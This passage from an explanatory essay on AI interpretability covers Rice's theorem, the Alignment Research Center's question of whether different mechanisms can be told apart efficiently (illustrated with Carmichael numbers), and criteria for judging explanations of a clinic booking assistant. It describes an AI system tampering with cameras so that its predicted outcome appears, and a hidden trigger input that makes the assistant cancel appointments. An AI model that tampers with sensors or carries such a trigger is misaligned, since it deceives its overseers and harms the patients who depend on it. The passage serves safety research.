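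Rice's theorem concerns the behaviour of programs, not their mechanisms. A lookup table and a search program that always give the same replies have the same behavioural properties, so the theorem doesn't rule out telling them apart by reading the code. The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory, whereas a language model with a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, although far too many to test.

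The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Anyone who reads the code of the clinic's fixed sequence can see that it never cancels an appointment. Engineers can write larger programs in ways that make such proofs easier, but they do not normally train networks with this aim.

### Can different mechanisms always be told apart efficiently?

A program may also produce the same output for two different reasons, and an investigator may want to know which one applied in a particular case. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, asks whether the investigator can always find this out in a reasonable amount of time, using an example from number theory.

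The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a smaller number *a*, multiplies *n* copies of *a* together, and divides by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, the number passes. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do some other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes for a different reason than a prime does. Subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

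In this case, a better test can tell the two apart. If *n* is prime, the only numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. The Rabin–Miller test looks for others. When it checks 561 starting with *a* = 2, it finds 67. Since 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, 561 can't be prime.

ARC is concerned about AI systems that choose actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show. A system might predict a picture of happy people because an action would make people happy, or because the action would tamper with the camera. If the two predictions come from different mechanisms, looking inside the system might reveal the difference. But if no efficient test separates them, even someone with all the weights could not tell which kind of prediction the system had made.

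ARC's article gives no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient test can separate. This is only weak evidence that a test always exists, partly because nobody has precisely defined "different mechanisms". The article gives a guess of about 20% for the chance that a formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. A test may also exist that nobody can find. For example, people knew the Fermat test long before they had a reliable way to separate primes from Carmichael numbers.

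ARC's fallback is to make the problem easier, for example by protecting sensors so well that tampering is harder than doing the task properly. The clinic could do something similar by checking the calendar when the assistant says "Booked", without working out why the assistant said it.

### What a satisfactory explanation would predict

Despite these difficulties, some explanations are better than others. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging explanations by how well they support prediction and generalisation. A satisfactory explanation should predict the effects of untried internal interventions and the system's behaviour on untested inputs.

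Suppose an investigator claims that the clinic's language model stores which slots are taken and offers the earliest free slot that meets the patient's conditions. They could write down predictions such as these before running the tests:

- If they exchange the stored bookings for Tuesday and Wednesday in the activations, the times offered on those two days will also change places.
- If they switch off neurons that the explanation leaves out, the offers will stay the same.
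- If a patient asks for "an afternoon after the 14th, but not a Friday", a combination absent from all earlier tests, the model will offer the earliest slot that fits.
- If no free slot is long enough for the appointment, the model will not offer one.

The investigator should also work out what simpler explanations would predict, as Sion did with the features of the text. A good explanation can also predict failures. For example, the account of the Pizza network predicts that the network will fail on numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

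The investigator also has to justify what the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring evidence that the omitted parts of a network make no difference. An explanation of how the booking assistant normally finds free slots could pass thousands of tests and still miss the fault triggered by 402517. To rule out such a fault, the investigator would have to account for every part of the network that can cause a cancellation.
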